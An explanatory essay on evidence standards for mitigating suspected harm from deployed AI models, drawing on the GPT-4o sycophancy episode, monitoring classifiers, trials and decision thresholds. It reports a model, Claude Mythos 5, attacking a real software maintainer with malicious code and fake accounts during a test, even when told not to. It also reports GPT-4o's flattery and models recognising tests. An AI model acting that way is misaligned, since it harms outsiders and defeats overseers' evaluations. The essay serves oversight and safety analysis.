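# How much evidence should trigger action when a deployed AI model is suspected of causing harm

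## What is being decided when a deployed model is suspected of harm?

Companies that run AI models for the public sometimes suspect that a model is causing financial, physical or psychological harm before anyone can show that it is. The early evidence tends to be poor. It may be a tester's unease, a run of complaints, or an internal study in which the heaviest users do badly for unknown reasons. The developer still has to decide whether to leave the model as it is, make a small change or withdraw it, and how much evidence would justify either of the last two. Epidemiologists and drug regulators have argued over similar questions for decades. AI developers have a much shorter record, and one of its best documented episodes is an update to ChatGPT that lasted about three and a half days.

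### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in the spring of 2025, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's fuller account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes an update that combined several changes to training, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One of them used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward signal, meaning a score that training pushes the model to raise. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, all of which count as sycophancy here.

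The update went through several kinds of review before launch. Offline evaluations, which score a model on prepared sets of questions, generally looked good. So did the A/B tests, in which randomly chosen users receive different versions of a product. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that users in those tests preferred the new version and were more likely to return to it daily. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, and no launch test tracked sycophancy. Experienced staff also spent time talking with the model, and some said it "felt" slightly off.

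The two accounts differ on how specific that warning was. According to OpenAI, the testers worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. The difference matters because a developer can test for a named fault more easily than for a vague unease. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

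OpenAI described its choice as whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update, and a week later called this the wrong decision. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, is fairly forgiving, because a release like this involves something like hundreds of measurements and AI researchers habitually trust a measurement over a gut feeling. That helps explain the decision but is weaker as a defense of it. People like being flattered, so a sycophantic model and a better model would both have done well in the A/B test, and the good result was little evidence of which one OpenAI had built.

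The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained right away. On Sunday the chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded in a post that recent updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying" (Live Science, *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*, 2025). Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation. Willison (2025) compared the two prompts. The old one included an instruction to match the user's "vibe", and the new one included an instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the old wording had not caused the problem and that the new wording was a stopgap. On Monday it began a full rollback to an earlier version, which took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

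OpenAI then promised to treat behavioural faults, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, reports that in September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had got worse on deception and on asking permission.

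### The suspicion, the evidence and the two errors

A suspicion of harm involves two claims, that the model behaves in a certain way and that the behaviour injures people. By that Sunday evening OpenAI had good evidence of the behaviour and very little of any injury. It said that sycophantic replies can "cause distress" and raise concerns about mental health, which is a claim about what might happen. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. But the reporters did not tie those cases to this one update, and people also have such crises without a chatbot. The injury was, and largely still is, a suspected harm, meaning an injury or loss that a model's behaviour may be causing, though nobody has yet established that it is.

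A signal is information that suggests such a link strongly enough to be worth checking but doesn't prove it. The testers' remark was one. Another had come in March, when Altman and other executives began receiving puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

A developer responding to a signal can make two errors: a false alarm, where it acts against a harm that is not real, or a missed harm, where it fails to act against one that is. If OpenAI had held the update back and the testers had been wrong, users would have waited a little longer for a model they would have liked. Because the testers were right, the launch instead gave users several days of a chatbot that egged them on. With the same evidence, a developer can reduce one error only by increasing the other. Acting more readily catches more real harms but also causes more false alarms. Better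 evidence reduces both errors, but it takes time to gather, and people keep using the model in the meantime. Waiting is also a decision, as Phillips and Goodman (2004) say of keeping the status quo in public health in *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill*.

False alarms are also much easier to see than missed harms. Users who lose a feature complain within hours, and some cancel their subscriptions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, in the spring of 2025 OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so a missed harm of that kind could continue without affecting any metric the company tracked. A developer that learns only from the mistakes it can see will tend, over time, to act too late.

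### The range of mitigations

A mitigation is any step that reduces a suspected harm, and most mitigations fall outside the choice between launching a model and withholding it. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists measures for catastrophic risks, ranging from restrictions on particular users, through limits on the model's features, its uses and how often people can call it, to complete shutdown. These measures all require the developer to control access to the model, so a developer that has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) can enforce very little.

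For the more ordinary harms of a chatbot, the options are roughly these, ordered from least to most by how much users and the developer would lose if the suspicion were false. The speeds are rough estimates, except for OpenAI's rollback.

| Mitigation | Cost if the suspicion is false | Speed | Ease of undoing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closer monitoring | Staff time and some user privacy | Hours to days to set up | Trivial |
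| Changed system prompt | Slightly worse or more guarded answers for everyone | Hours | One edit |
| Warning to users | Irritation, some needless worry, less attention to the next warning | Hours to days | Easy to remove, hard to make people forget |
| Output filter | Legitimate answers blocked | Days with an existing filter, weeks for a new one | Easy |
| Limits for some users or uses | Large for the people affected, nothing for the rest | Hours to days | Easy, if those people have not left |
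| Retraining | Computing and staff time, plus the risk of new faults | Weeks or more | Fairly easy if the developer keeps the old version |
| Rollback | Every improvement since the earlier version | About 24 hours at OpenAI | Easy in principle |
| Withdrawal | The whole product, and whatever others have built on it | Hours to days | Technically easy, but users and trust may not return |

Unlike the other steps, closer monitoring protects nobody until the developer acts on what it finds. It is useful because it helps the developer target those other steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions, for instance, checking inputs for signs of an attack and reading a model's written reasoning for harmful plans.

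Each prompt change or filter has little downside, but the downsides add up, particularly if nobody removes the ones that turn out to be unnecessary. In January, OpenAI (2026) listed unnecessary refusals and "overly cautious or preachy responses" among the things users wanted fixed. Narrower limits avoid some of this by applying only where the danger is thought to lie. OpenAI has introduced age prediction, for example, to identify users under 18. For an emergency, O'Brien and colleagues instead suggest cutting off most users while keeping access for a list of approved customers, such as emergency services, for whom losing the model would itself be dangerous.

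A rollback removes only the problems that the earlier version doesn't have. OpenAI returned its users to a version from late March, known internally as GG, but Altman's complaint about "the last couple of" updates covered that version too. The rollback therefore removed the worst of the behaviour and left some of it in place. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

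GPT-4o also shows how withdrawing a model can hurt its users. OpenAI removed it in August 2025 as part of the move to GPT-5, not in response to suspected harm, so the users' reaction shows the effect of withdrawal alone. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a user whom the model had "helped" through anxiety and depression, in a post that drew 10,000 upvotes. Altman announced within days that the model would return. OpenAI did not permanently retire it from ChatGPT until February 2026, when, according to the company, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

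The disruption caused by withdrawing a model depends on how much people rely on it. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many people had come to rely on either. They expect dependence to grow as customers build models into more sensitive work. Withdrawing a model that would disrupt little in its first week can disrupt a great deal a year later, which is a reason to take early signals seriously even though they are the weakest a developer will get.

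The table does not show how well each mitigation works, which would be the most useful thing to know. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) classifies the responses reported in 9,705 entries from three AI incident databases. It does not establish whether organisations carried out those responses or whether they reduced any harm. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of the engineering literature, finds that existing responses are mainly guardrails and automated retraining, and calls for a catalogue that would match causes and severity to suitable corrections. Until one exists, developers have to guess how much a mitigation would help, as well as how likely the harm is.

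### Investigating, mitigating and concluding

When a deployed model is suspected of harm, it is easy to confuse three decisions: whether to investigate, whether to act in the meantime, and whether to declare the harm established. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguishes them in writing. Its quarterly *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* lists medicines for which staff have found a potential signal. A listing means that the agency is evaluating the signal, not that the medicine carries the risk, and the agency adds that it is not suggesting that patients stop taking it. After the evaluation, the FDA may find no association and do nothing. Or it may find that the drug "may be associated" with the risk, which is enough to allow responses ranging from gathering more data or changing the label to withdrawal.

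Each decision can have its own standard of evidence because the consequences of a mistake differ. A needless investigation wastes some staff time, so a hunch from a few experienced testers is enough to start one. The main limit is how many hunches a team can investigate. O'Brien and colleagues warn of "alert fatigue", where staff who receive too many alarms stop attending to them.

How much evidence a mitigation needs depends on the mitigation. The British medical statistician Austin Bradford Hill gave the classic statement of this principle in a 1965 lecture, which Phillips and Goodman quote at length. Hill thought slight evidence could justify restricting a drug for morning sickness and fair evidence could justify replacing a probably carcinogenic oil in a workplace, but making people give up cigarettes or a fuel they like to burn at home would need very strong evidence. Every mitigation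 has an action threshold, which is the probability of harm above which it does better than the next least burdensome alternative. Other things equal, the threshold is higher when a false alarm would do more harm. Phillips and Goodman accept Hill's principle but object to his first example, because he assumed without support that pregnant women would lose little by going without the drug. Developers can easily make the same mistake when they judge that restricting a chatbot would do little harm, because other people bear the effects of the restriction.

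Deciding what to conclude from the evidence is different from deciding whether to act on it. Phillips and Goodman report that Hill thought the stakes should not influence the scientific interpretation of evidence. A weak study is still weak when the feared injury is terrible. The stakes should affect the decision to act, and can justify acting on a study that everyone openly calls weak.

Seen this way, OpenAI skipped a step before the launch by asking whether to withhold the update before asking whether to investigate. The testers' unease surely justified looking for whatever was bothering them. Whether it also justified withholding the update is arguable, though a short delay is one of the least burdensome mitigations. By Sunday the company had the order right, since it changed the prompt first and worked out what had gone wrong afterwards. Hill defends this kind of sequence in *The Environment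 and Disease*. For him, the decisive question is whether changing the suspected cause would change how often the bad outcome occurs, and action need not always wait for research into how it does so.

A mitigation can also provide evidence about the cause. Hill notes that if the outcome becomes rarer after the suspected cause is removed, that is sometimes the strongest support for a causal claim. To get this evidence, the developer has to measure the outcome before and after the mitigation, and preferably change one thing at a time. OpenAI changed the prompt on Sunday night and started replacing the model on Monday. That was probably right for its users, but it left little chance of learning what the prompt change had achieved by itself.

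If these decisions are merged, each may come to require as much evidence as the most demanding one. If outsiders treat a changed prompt as an admission that the model caused harm, the developer has a motive to wait for proof before changing even a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues list legal and reputational risk among the disincentives to act. If outsiders treat an internal study the same way, the developer has a motive not to run it. The FDA says twice on one page that a listed drug has not been found to carry the risk under investigation, presumably because readers keep mistaking the investigation for a finding.

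## What does early evidence of harm look like, and how much does it show?

The first evidence that a deployed model is hurting people usually comes from complaints, case reports, automated scans of conversations, usage statistics, A/B tests or simulated tests. Each tends to be misleading in a different way. A developer who knows how a source misleads can often correct for it, or at least work out what to check next.

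### Complaints and case reports

User complaints are the first evidence of harm to arrive, but they don't show how common a problem is, because a developer can't count the people who had the same experience and said nothing. Complaints also reveal some faults better than others. Users reported GPT-4o's flattery right away because it annoyed them, but someone who is slowly becoming dependent on a chatbot may enjoy it and so be unlikely to complain.

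Public counts of AI incidents also aren't adjusted for how much people use AI. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and argues that the rise signals a widening gap between the pace of deployment and the capacity to check what companies deploy. The gap may be widening, but the totals can't show it, because AI use grew too. ChatGPT alone went from 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025 to 800 million in October, a figure from Sam Altman that appears in Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. The 55% rise in incidents from 2024 to 2025 is therefore compatible with a falling risk per user, but also with a rising one, particularly if the counts are severe underestimates, as Williams and Scurrell believe.

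Scattered complaints are more useful when pooled. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, imagine a hospital that uses language models for three kinds of summary. Staff occasionally flag missing information in each, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. When the hospital combines the flags, it finds that the errors occur when the input is too long. This suggests that chatbot developers should sort complaints by what the model did, as well as by product or country.

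Case reports give much more detail about far fewer people. The nearly 50 mental health crises that Hill and Valentino-DeVries found are hard to interpret without the base rate, meaning how often such crises occur anyway. If one person in 10,000 had a severe crisis each year regardless of chatbot use (an invented figure), there would be 50,000 crises a year among 500 million users, or nearly 1,000 a week. Fifty known cases are therefore almost no evidence of whether ChatGPT makes such crises more common.

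A case report can still show how an injury came about, especially when the full conversation survives. If a transcript shows a model urging someone to stop taking a medicine, and the person then stops and falls ill, the model's part in that illness is hard to dismiss, however rare such cases are. The developer then knows that the harm can happen, but needs to find out how often before choosing a mitigation that affects every user.

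### Scanning conversations for rare events

Nobody can read hundreds of millions of conversations, so developers run automated classifiers over them. These are often language models that answer a fixed question about each conversation, such as whether the user shows signs of delusion. The best-known estimates of how many users are in trouble come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). OpenAI estimated that, of the users active in a given week, 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users fall into more than one group.

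With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. Windows Central described the first group as users "actively turning to the AI bot for mental health help", but OpenAI measured neither how many users sought such help nor how many ChatGPT had made ill. Any population of 800 million includes many people who are psychotic or suicidal, and some of them probably turn to a chatbot because they are in crisis. To learn whether ChatGPT contributes, researchers would have to compare its users with similar people who don't use it, or randomly assign users to two versions and compare the results. OpenAI's estimates include neither comparison.

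The prevalence estimates are more useful for judging how bad a harm would be if it were real. If half a million vulnerable people talk to a model every week, a small increase in the share of dangerous replies could harm many of them. But prevalence hardly affects the probability that the model is to blame.

A classifier's flags are also less reliable when the condition is rare. Suppose OpenAI's 0.07% is the true prevalence and a hypothetical classifier has 90% sensitivity, meaning it catches 90% of real cases. Out of a million users, 700 would be real cases, and the classifier would flag 630 of them. The number of the other 999,300 users it wrongly flags depends heavily on its specificity, the share of unaffected users it correctly leaves unflagged.

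| Specificity (invented) | True flags per million users | False flags per million users | Share of flags that are true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99.9% | 630 | 999 | about 39% |
| 99% | 630 | 9,993 | about 6% |

Even if a classifier is right about 99% of unaffected users, 94% of its flags are wrong because so few users are affected. Counting every flag as a case would overestimate the prevalence about fifteenfold. OpenAI acknowledges the problem, says it has to tolerate some false positives to find enough of the real cases, and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

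A developer who suspects an update will mostly want to know whether flags have increased, but the increase can be a poor guide to harm. With 99% specificity, if the update doubled the number of real cases, flags would rise by only about 6%. If the update harmed nobody but raised the rate of false flags from 1% to 1.1% of unaffected users, flags would rise by about 9%, making it look more dangerous than the harmful update.

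Such a shift in the error rate is quite likely after an update. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, note that many of their classifiers grade the model's own replies, so an affectionate model may trigger them regardless of what the user does, and that when a single message is enough to flag a conversation, longer conversations produce more false positives. An update that only made ChatGPT chattier could therefore appear to harm users' mental health.

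The usual remedy is to check the flags with a second, more careful test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company did this when it searched for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Anthropic's model Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. An earlier scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts had found only three of the four because it left out some transcripts in which the model had internet access.

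In the example with 99% specificity, a second, equally accurate test would raise the share of flags that are correct from 6% to about 85%. This assumes the tests make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic if both are language models with similar training. Kellogg and colleagues stress that models used as judges need validation and oversight too. For mental health, it isn't obvious what to validate them against. When clinicians rated whether ChatGPT's replies were acceptable, they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

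### Correlations between use and wellbeing

The paper by Phang and colleagues is half of a joint project that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published in March 2025, and it is still a good guide to what a developer can learn from its own data. The first part analysed people who talked to ChatGPT aloud through its Advanced Voice Mode. It compared "power users", who ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day, with a random sample of voice users. Classifiers searched more than 3 million conversations, which no person read, for signs such as loneliness or affection towards the model. The analysis also included survey responses from 4,076 users.

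Power users showed more of these signs than the comparison group, although the two groups gave similar survey answers. Most of the roughly 6,000 power users rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, but a small number showed the signs in more than half of their conversations, which an average over all users would hide. The researchers also followed power users over three months and found a small group whose emotional use was growing, but couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or events in the users' lives had caused the growth.

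That last difficulty is confounding, where a third factor produces a misleading association, as when lonely people use chatbots more. In the project's early sample of nearly 400,000 ChatGPT conversations, most classifiers fired between 3 and 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. When the researchers assigned people to voice or text at random, they found no clear evidence that voice makes people emotional, and concluded that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. A developer acting on the first result might have restricted voice without protecting anyone.

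*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) fully describes the second part of the project, which used random assignment. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. Each participant was in one of nine groups and used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Each group used text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

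On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialising slightly less. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes. After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, people in the two voice groups were 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely, on a scale from 1 to 4, than those who typed, and less dependent on the chatbot. People who had personal conversations were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topics. These differences are tiny, and many faded or reversed among heavier users.

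In a randomised trial, people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This is the trial's most relevant result for suspected harm, but it is a correlation and should not be given the weight of a randomised result. The researchers randomised the voice and the topic, but participants chose how long to talk, and those who socialised less at the start tended to use ChatGPT more. The correlation between time spent and the change in socialising was about −0.22, so time spent accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in that change.

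A subtler problem is that the comparison of voice with text adjusts for time spent. People talked for about 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 minutes by text, so the voice itself increased use. Adjusting for time therefore removes part of the effect that the random assignment was meant to reveal. A developer wants to know the full effect of giving people the voice feature, including any effect of longer use.

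The trial also provides little evidence about the people who cause the most concern. The average participant used ChatGPT for 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. More than 60% of recruits did not complete the study, and they may have differed from those who did. The project gave OpenAI a good reason to look closely at its heaviest users, but much weaker evidence that ChatGPT was harming them.

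### A/B tests and longer trials

Random assignment protects an A/B test from this kind of confounding. The test's weakness is that it typically measures whether users like a version and come back to it. The GPT-4o launch suggested that both can improve while users' lives get worse.

The strongest evidence on this point comes from a newer paper, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran two randomised trials with 3,534 British adults. They altered the internal workings of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions whose manner ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. In the main trial, 2,028 people talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single conversation and came back a month later, so the researchers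 could compare regular users with people who had hardly used the model.

After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth conversation, the gap was 4 points, so an A/B test that stopped after one session would have overestimated the lasting appeal of the relationship-seeking versions nearly threefold. Meanwhile, attachment grew. People who talked to the relationship-seeking versions felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended than the others did, and although this sadness rose over the month in both groups, it rose faster in theirs. They didn't find these versions more helpful, and four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health.

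Both appeal and attachment were highest for moderately warm versions and fell when the model became too intense. A developer that adjusted a chatbot's personality until appeal ratings stopped rising would therefore end up close to the point where attachment peaks. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already somewhat on the warm side of their scale.

This is far better evidence of cause than anything in the March 2025 project, because the researchers varied the suspected cause. It is less clear whether it is evidence of injury. A lack of benefit isn't an injury, and feeling sad at the end of a conversation is a fairly mild form of attachment. The trial also lasted only a month, with short daily conversations that participants had agreed to have. It does show that a company can measure more than approval in a randomised test, if it chooses to and is willing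 to wait several weeks for the results.

### Updating on a flawed study

The likelihood ratio is the standard tool for working out how much a result like these should change a developer's estimate that a harm is real. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if the harm is real than if it is not. The developer states the starting probability as odds and multiplies them by the ratio, which gives the updated odds.

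In an invented case, a developer updates its chatbot, and a month later an analyst reports that people on the new version show more emotional dependence than people still on the old one. Based on earlier updates, the developer had put the chance of such a harm at 4%, or odds of 1 to 24. The chance of seeing this result is 60% if the update increases dependence and 10% if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is therefore 6, which raises the odds to 6 to 24, or a probability of 20%.

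Then a colleague notices that the update went to the heaviest users first, and heavy users tend to score higher on dependence anyway. Given that flaw, a harmless update might have had a 30% chance of producing the same result. The ratio falls to 2, the odds of harm become 2 to 24, and the probability of harm drops to about 8%, even though the data are the same.

Still, 8% is twice the developer's starting estimate. Finding a flaw in a study usually only moves the likelihood ratio closer to 1, though people who find one often talk as if they had refuted the study. A ratio of exactly 1 would mean that the evidence is equally probable whether or not the model is causing harm, so the estimate should stay the same. OpenAI's A/B results before the GPT-4o launch had a ratio close to 1 as a test for sycophancy.

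The starting probability of harm matters as much as the study, and it is harder to defend. Two managers who agree on a likelihood ratio of 6 but start from 1% and 15% will end at about 6% and 51%. Their argument will sound like a disagreement about the study, but they differ only on the starting probability, so it would help to discuss how often past updates caused problems. A developer that has few past updates, or has never checked them for this harm, has little basis for choosing one starting probability and should probably try several.

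Weak evidence can add up if the sources are independent. A second independent source that also had a ratio of 2 would raise the 8% to 14%. But if a newspaper article about AI dependence prompted users to complain and also changed how they answered the developer's survey, counting both the complaints and the survey would count the article twice.

### Simulated tests and replays

Developers can also look for a fault in simulated conversations, without waiting for users to run into it, but the simulations may be unrealistic. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company built its mental health tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the error rates don't represent ordinary use. On one such test, the previous version of GPT-5 met OpenAI's standard 27% of the time and the new version 92%, an 89% drop in failures. Failures also fell in real conversations,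 but by less, with the company estimating a 65% drop.

A more powerful method is to take a saved real conversation, stop just before the worrying reply and let another version of the model continue. Everything up to that point is identical, so if the two versions behave differently over many runs, the difference between the versions is the cause. The developer can also keep the same version and edit the conversation to find out which piece of information changed the model's behavior.

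In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a study of an incident that took place in July while it was testing the hacking skills of several models. The models had open internet access and some safety filters were turned off, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, was supposed to retrieve data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs it took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

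In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as part of the simulation, so the attack might have been an honest mistake. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation. The researchers took the model's summary of its work from just before the attack, added statements that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue with simulated tools. Mythos 5 went on attacking in every run they observed, even with 16 such additions. When they asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. When explicitly told not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. A mistaken belief about the maintainer therefore can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also resumed the same task with other models. Of the seven whose results they reported, only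 Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked.

Replays work less well when a model can tell that it is in one. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of these results because its reasoning so often treated the situation as simulated. In their larger set of 100 invented scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, and the later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. But Anthropic's later models also mentioned much more often that they might be in a test, so the researchers couldn't say how much of the improvement came from better conduct and how much from recognising the test.

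When the suspected harm is to users, replay has a more basic limit, because the developer can rerun only the model's half of the conversation. The user's saved messages were replies to the original version, so if another version answers differently, nobody knows what the user would have written next or done afterward. A second model can simulate the user, but then the result depends on how well it imitates a person in distress, which is very hard to check. Phang and colleagues add that harm from repeated use may not appear within any single conversation.

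In the invented case, replays could establish that the new version encourages users to rely on it more than the old one did, but not that users become more dependent as a result. The March 2025 trial is a reason to be cautious about assuming they do, because the engaging voice produced more emotional replies than the neutral one and users did not clearly respond in kind. The developer could run the replays within days, but measuring the effect on people would require something closer to Kirk and colleagues' trial, with users on both versions for weeks.

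## How likely must the harm be before a mitigation is worth taking?

A developer that has estimated the probability that its model is causing harm needs to compare that estimate with the probability at which a mitigation becomes worth taking. A short calculation gives this threshold.

### Deriving the threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the harm is real, and *H* the total loss it would cause if the developer left the model alone. Doing nothing then has an expected loss of *pH*, the loss multiplied by its probability. A mitigation costs *C* whether or not the harm is real and removes a fraction *e* of the harm. Its expected loss is therefore *C* plus the expected harm that remains, *p*(1 − *e*)*H*. It beats doing nothing when

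*C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*H* < *pH*, which simplifies to *p* > *C*/(*eH*).

The probability of harm needed to justify a mitigation rises with the mitigation's downsides and falls as the harm gets worse or the mitigation gets more effective. If the downsides outweigh the harm the mitigation would remove, it isn't worth taking even when the harm is certain.

The terms *p* and *H* are easy to confuse. Here *p* is the probability that the model injures anyone at all, and the number of people it would injure belongs in *H*. A developer that lowers both because the injury is rare has counted the rarity twice and will act too late. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar mistake in medicine, where doctors use the same event, such as a new blood clot, both to define the disease and to measure the damage it does. The paper's solution is to treat the disease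 as certain and ask whether the damage is large enough to justify treatment. Likewise, a developer that already knows its model injures some people can set *p* to 1 and ask whether *H* exceeds *C*/*e*.

Doctors have had this rule since 1975, when the physicians Pauker and Kassirer published *Therapeutic Decision Making*. They considered a patient who may have a disease, after all the useful tests are done. Treatment would cause a loss if the patient is healthy and a net benefit, after allowing for side effects, if the patient is sick. The doctor should treat if the probability of disease exceeds the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the net benefit. In the notation above, the loss is *C* and the net benefit is *eH* − *C*, so their sum is *eH* and the threshold is again *C*/(*eH*).

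Doctors often reason this way without doing the arithmetic. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, they may treat malaria, which can kill quickly, even when it is not very probable, but want to be nearly certain of a diagnosis before starting chemotherapy. However, Djulbegovic and colleagues say that calculated thresholds have often looked implausibly different from the ones doctors use, possibly because the calculations leave out things that doctors and patients care about.

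### Choosing among several mitigations

Developers can usually choose from more than one mitigation. In the invented case of the chatbot update that may be making users emotionally dependent, suppose the harm, if real, is 100 units and the developer is considering three mitigations.

| Mitigation | Cost | Share of harm removed | Threshold against doing nothing | Threshold against the next cheaper option |
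| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt change | 1 | 30% | 3% | 3% |
| Feature restriction | 10 | 60% | 17% | 30% |
| Rollback | 35 | 95% | 37% | 71% |

The formula gives the fourth column directly. For the last column, the developer divides the more expensive option's extra cost by the extra harm it removes. The restriction costs 9 more than the prompt change and removes 30 more units of harm, so its threshold is 9/30, or 30%. The rollback costs 25 more than the restriction and removes 35 more units, so its threshold is 25/35, or about 71%.

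Based on the expected losses, the last column is the one to use. The developer's estimate fell from 20% to about 8% after a colleague noticed a flaw in the study.

| Probability of harm | Do nothing | Prompt change | Feature restriction | Rollback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8% | 8 | 6.6 | 13.2 | 35.4 |
| 20% | 20 | 15 | 18 | 36 |
| 50% | 50 | 36 | 30 | 37.5 |
| 80% | 80 | 57 | 42 | 39 |

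At 20%, the prompt change (15) does better than the restriction (18), which does better than doing nothing (20). A developer that looked only at the fourth column would restrict the feature. But the restriction has 9 more units of downside than the prompt change and prevents 6 more units of expected harm. People who argue for a drastic step often compare it with inaction, which makes the step look better than it is whenever a milder one would prevent much of the same harm.

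The prompt change is also the best option when the probability of harm is 8%. The flaw in the study cut the probability by more than half but didn't change what the developer should do that day, so the team had no reason to settle the argument before changing the prompt.

The table treats the mitigations as alternatives, but these thresholds can change if a developer adds the restriction to a prompt change already in place. If the two work independently, the restriction removes 60% of the 70 units of harm that remain after the prompt change, and its threshold is 10/42, or about 24%. The thresholds can also change when one option is never the best choice. If the restriction removed only 40% of the harm, it would beat the prompt change only above 90%, but the rollback would beat the restriction above 45%. The developer should then drop the restriction and compare the rollback with the prompt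 change, which gives a threshold of about 52%.

### Why 5% significance is not an action threshold

Researchers commonly call a result statistically significant if data at least as extreme would occur less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. This describes how surprising the data would be if the model were harmless, not how likely the model is to be harmless. The 5% threshold also doesn't depend on the downsides of any mitigation.

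Suppose the developer runs a study that has an 80% chance of giving a significant result if the update increases dependence and a 5% chance if it doesn't. A developer that initially thought an increase 4% likely would be at 40% after a significant result, which is enough for the restriction but not the rollback. One that started at 1% would reach only 14%, which is enough for the prompt change alone. One that started at 20% would still be at 5% after a non-significant result, which is above the threshold for the prompt change, so the lack of a significant effect is a poor reason to leave a prompt as it is.

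A study's failure to detect harm is an even poorer reason for inaction when the study is small. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) discusses an influential 1978 experiment in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed rats dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants. There were 50 female rats at each dose, too few to detect one extra cancer per hundred rats at the lowest dose. The same proportion of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would be 8 million people.

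The 5% figure is only a convention. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, quotes a statistics textbook of the time that said there was "nothing sacred" about the usual significance levels. Manski (2019), in *Treatment Choice With Trial Data*, argues that researchers who want to inform treatment choices should replace hypothesis tests with statistical decision theory, which evaluates a rule for using data by the consequences of the choices the rule leads to.

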